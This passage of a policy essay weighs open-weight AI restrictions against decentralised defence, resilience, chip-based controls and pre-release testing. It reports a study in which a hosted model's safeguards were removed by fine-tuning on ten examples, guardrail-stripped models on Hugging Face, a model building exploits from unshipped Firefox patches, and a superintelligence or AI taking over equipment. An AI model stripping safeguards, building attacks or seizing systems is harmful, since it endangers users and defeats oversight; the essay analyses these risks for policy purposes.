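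These figures show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total danger. At H100 prices, $160 million buys roughly 4,000 to 5,300 chips, about 1% of the number in Plan A's imagined secret project. An office worker who ignores a company ban on chatbots is also a poor guide to what a terrorist would do. Whether restriction backfires depends on how many dangerous users it stops and how many it only makes harder to detect.

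Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, has better evidence that a ban would widen the gap between countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud-computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A country without the chips or money to train a model can still download a small one and adapt it to its own language and laws. Without open-weight models, such a country would depend on foreign companies, and the Fable order showed that foreign users can lose a hosted model in one evening.

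A ban would also leave some closed models vulnerable to attack. According to a study that Gomes cites, researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, by training it on as few as ten examples through OpenAI's own customisation service, for less than $0.20. The comparison with widely distributed models is limited, because a provider can repair or close such a service.

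In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes proposes letting weights circulate freely while building safeguards into new chips, under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly, and a chip that missed a report would lose some of its abilities. Gomes admits that governments could misuse the chips to watch legitimate research or hurt competitors, so he wants several parties to approve any enforcement. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. His proposal would not restrict people who download models, but it would need many of the same controls as the treaty plans.

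### Making attacks harder to carry out

As an alternative, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes in *d/acc* to build protection faster than weapons. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Researchers would prioritize technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack and that do not give more power to a central authority.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, and people carry pocket devices that test the air for the new virus. Most buildings have good filters, and the instructions for making a vaccine are public. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

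Modest defences can achieve this because their effects multiply. Suppose each patient would infect three others. If clean air halved that number and simple precautions cut the rest by 40%, each patient would infect 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink. The same defences would fail against a virus whose carriers would otherwise each infect eight people, because each would still infect 2.4.

Defences like these also help when the central authority is wrong. Buterin points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

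Scher and colleagues call such work noble but insufficient. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have the new tools first. Superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. They offer no estimate to support that confidence, but the possibility alone means that defence cannot guarantee safety.

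Buterin partly agrees, because he also wants ways to slow AI down. He would begin with legal liability for users, companies that offer AI services, and developers. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and causes a disaster. That would give owners a reason to secure their equipment, though it seems harsh on a hospital that cannot afford good security.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could secretly exempt an army. He would leave consumer hardware alone, and expects the inconvenience of a weekly connection to discourage governments from extending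 the system to it. So even this well-known programme for decentralised safety includes a worldwide off switch as a fallback. Buterin calls both liability and the switch temporary stopgaps, because within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

### Is defence keeping pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, their main approach to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to spread roughly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and argue that if so, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse.

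They defended this view in 2026 against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government powers. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands gains a few months at most and depends on a single barrier. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier would fail everywhere at once, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

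Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent comes from computer security. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. For years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. Language models add to this ability to find flaws, so Kapoor and Narayanan see them as a further step in a transition defenders have already managed once.

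In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the widely used video program FFmpeg. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* treats Mythos as a test of whether limiting access to one provider's model controls the ability itself or only who can use it easily, and concludes that the barrier did not last long. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*. That rating was for general ability, and open-weight models are further behind in cyber skills.

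Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls such an interval an "adaptation buffer". On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she explained that it runs from the first demonstration of an ability until the ability becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability that has already spread to a given extent, and notes that controlling the spread becomes harder as more developers appear.

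The value of a buffer depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose AI reveals many flaws, and each month an organisation repairs a fixed share of those that remain.

| Share repaired each month | Still open after six months | Still open after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% |

A browser company that updates its users automatically might resemble the first row, and a hospital with old equipment might resemble the last. Six more months would make a large difference to an organisation in the middle. The hospital would still have over half its flaws after a year, so it needs money and staff more than delay.

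Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They do not expect a smooth transition, and expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. In the internet's early days, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and defenders needed time to catch up. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security tests of these weaker organisations and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. They admit that the American government has done little so far, partly because building resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

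The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mythos found many flaws before attackers did, and GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face defend itself, but GLM-5.3 used Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users to create working attacks. Better tools for finding flaws may therefore make well-run organisations safer but leave slow ones more exposed for a time.

In biology, defenders can also screen DNA orders, and trusted experts can try to get past those checks to find gaps. These defenses would do little against the danger that most worries MIRI, a superintelligence that looks for weaknesses its human opponents have missed.

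### Rules for developers and hosts only

Governments could also regulate the companies that publish and host models rather than the people who use them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, proposes tests that become stricter as models become more capable. Developers might eventually share the weights of the most dangerous models only with verified users, much as hospitals limit access to medical records.

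At present each developer decides whether its own model is safe to release. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more testing. It trained a version to do malicious tasks, decided that version was no more dangerous than existing models, and published gpt-oss's weights. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the American government's voluntary safety review would not fill this gap, because it appears to exempt open-weight models from American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI as well as Chinese ones.

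Testing models before release, the last point at which copying can be prevented, would catch some dangers without requiring home inspections. But testers can miss things, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models from which users have removed the guardrails. Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how effective these will be, or how much risk open-weight models add to what closed ones already pose.

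The rules would also fail if even one developer released a dangerous model. If ten organisations could each publish such a model, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding it back, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 90%.

Governments might then feel pressure to go further. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every new release, or limit where AI researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that without a stated limit, governments will demand more power each time AI gains a new ability.
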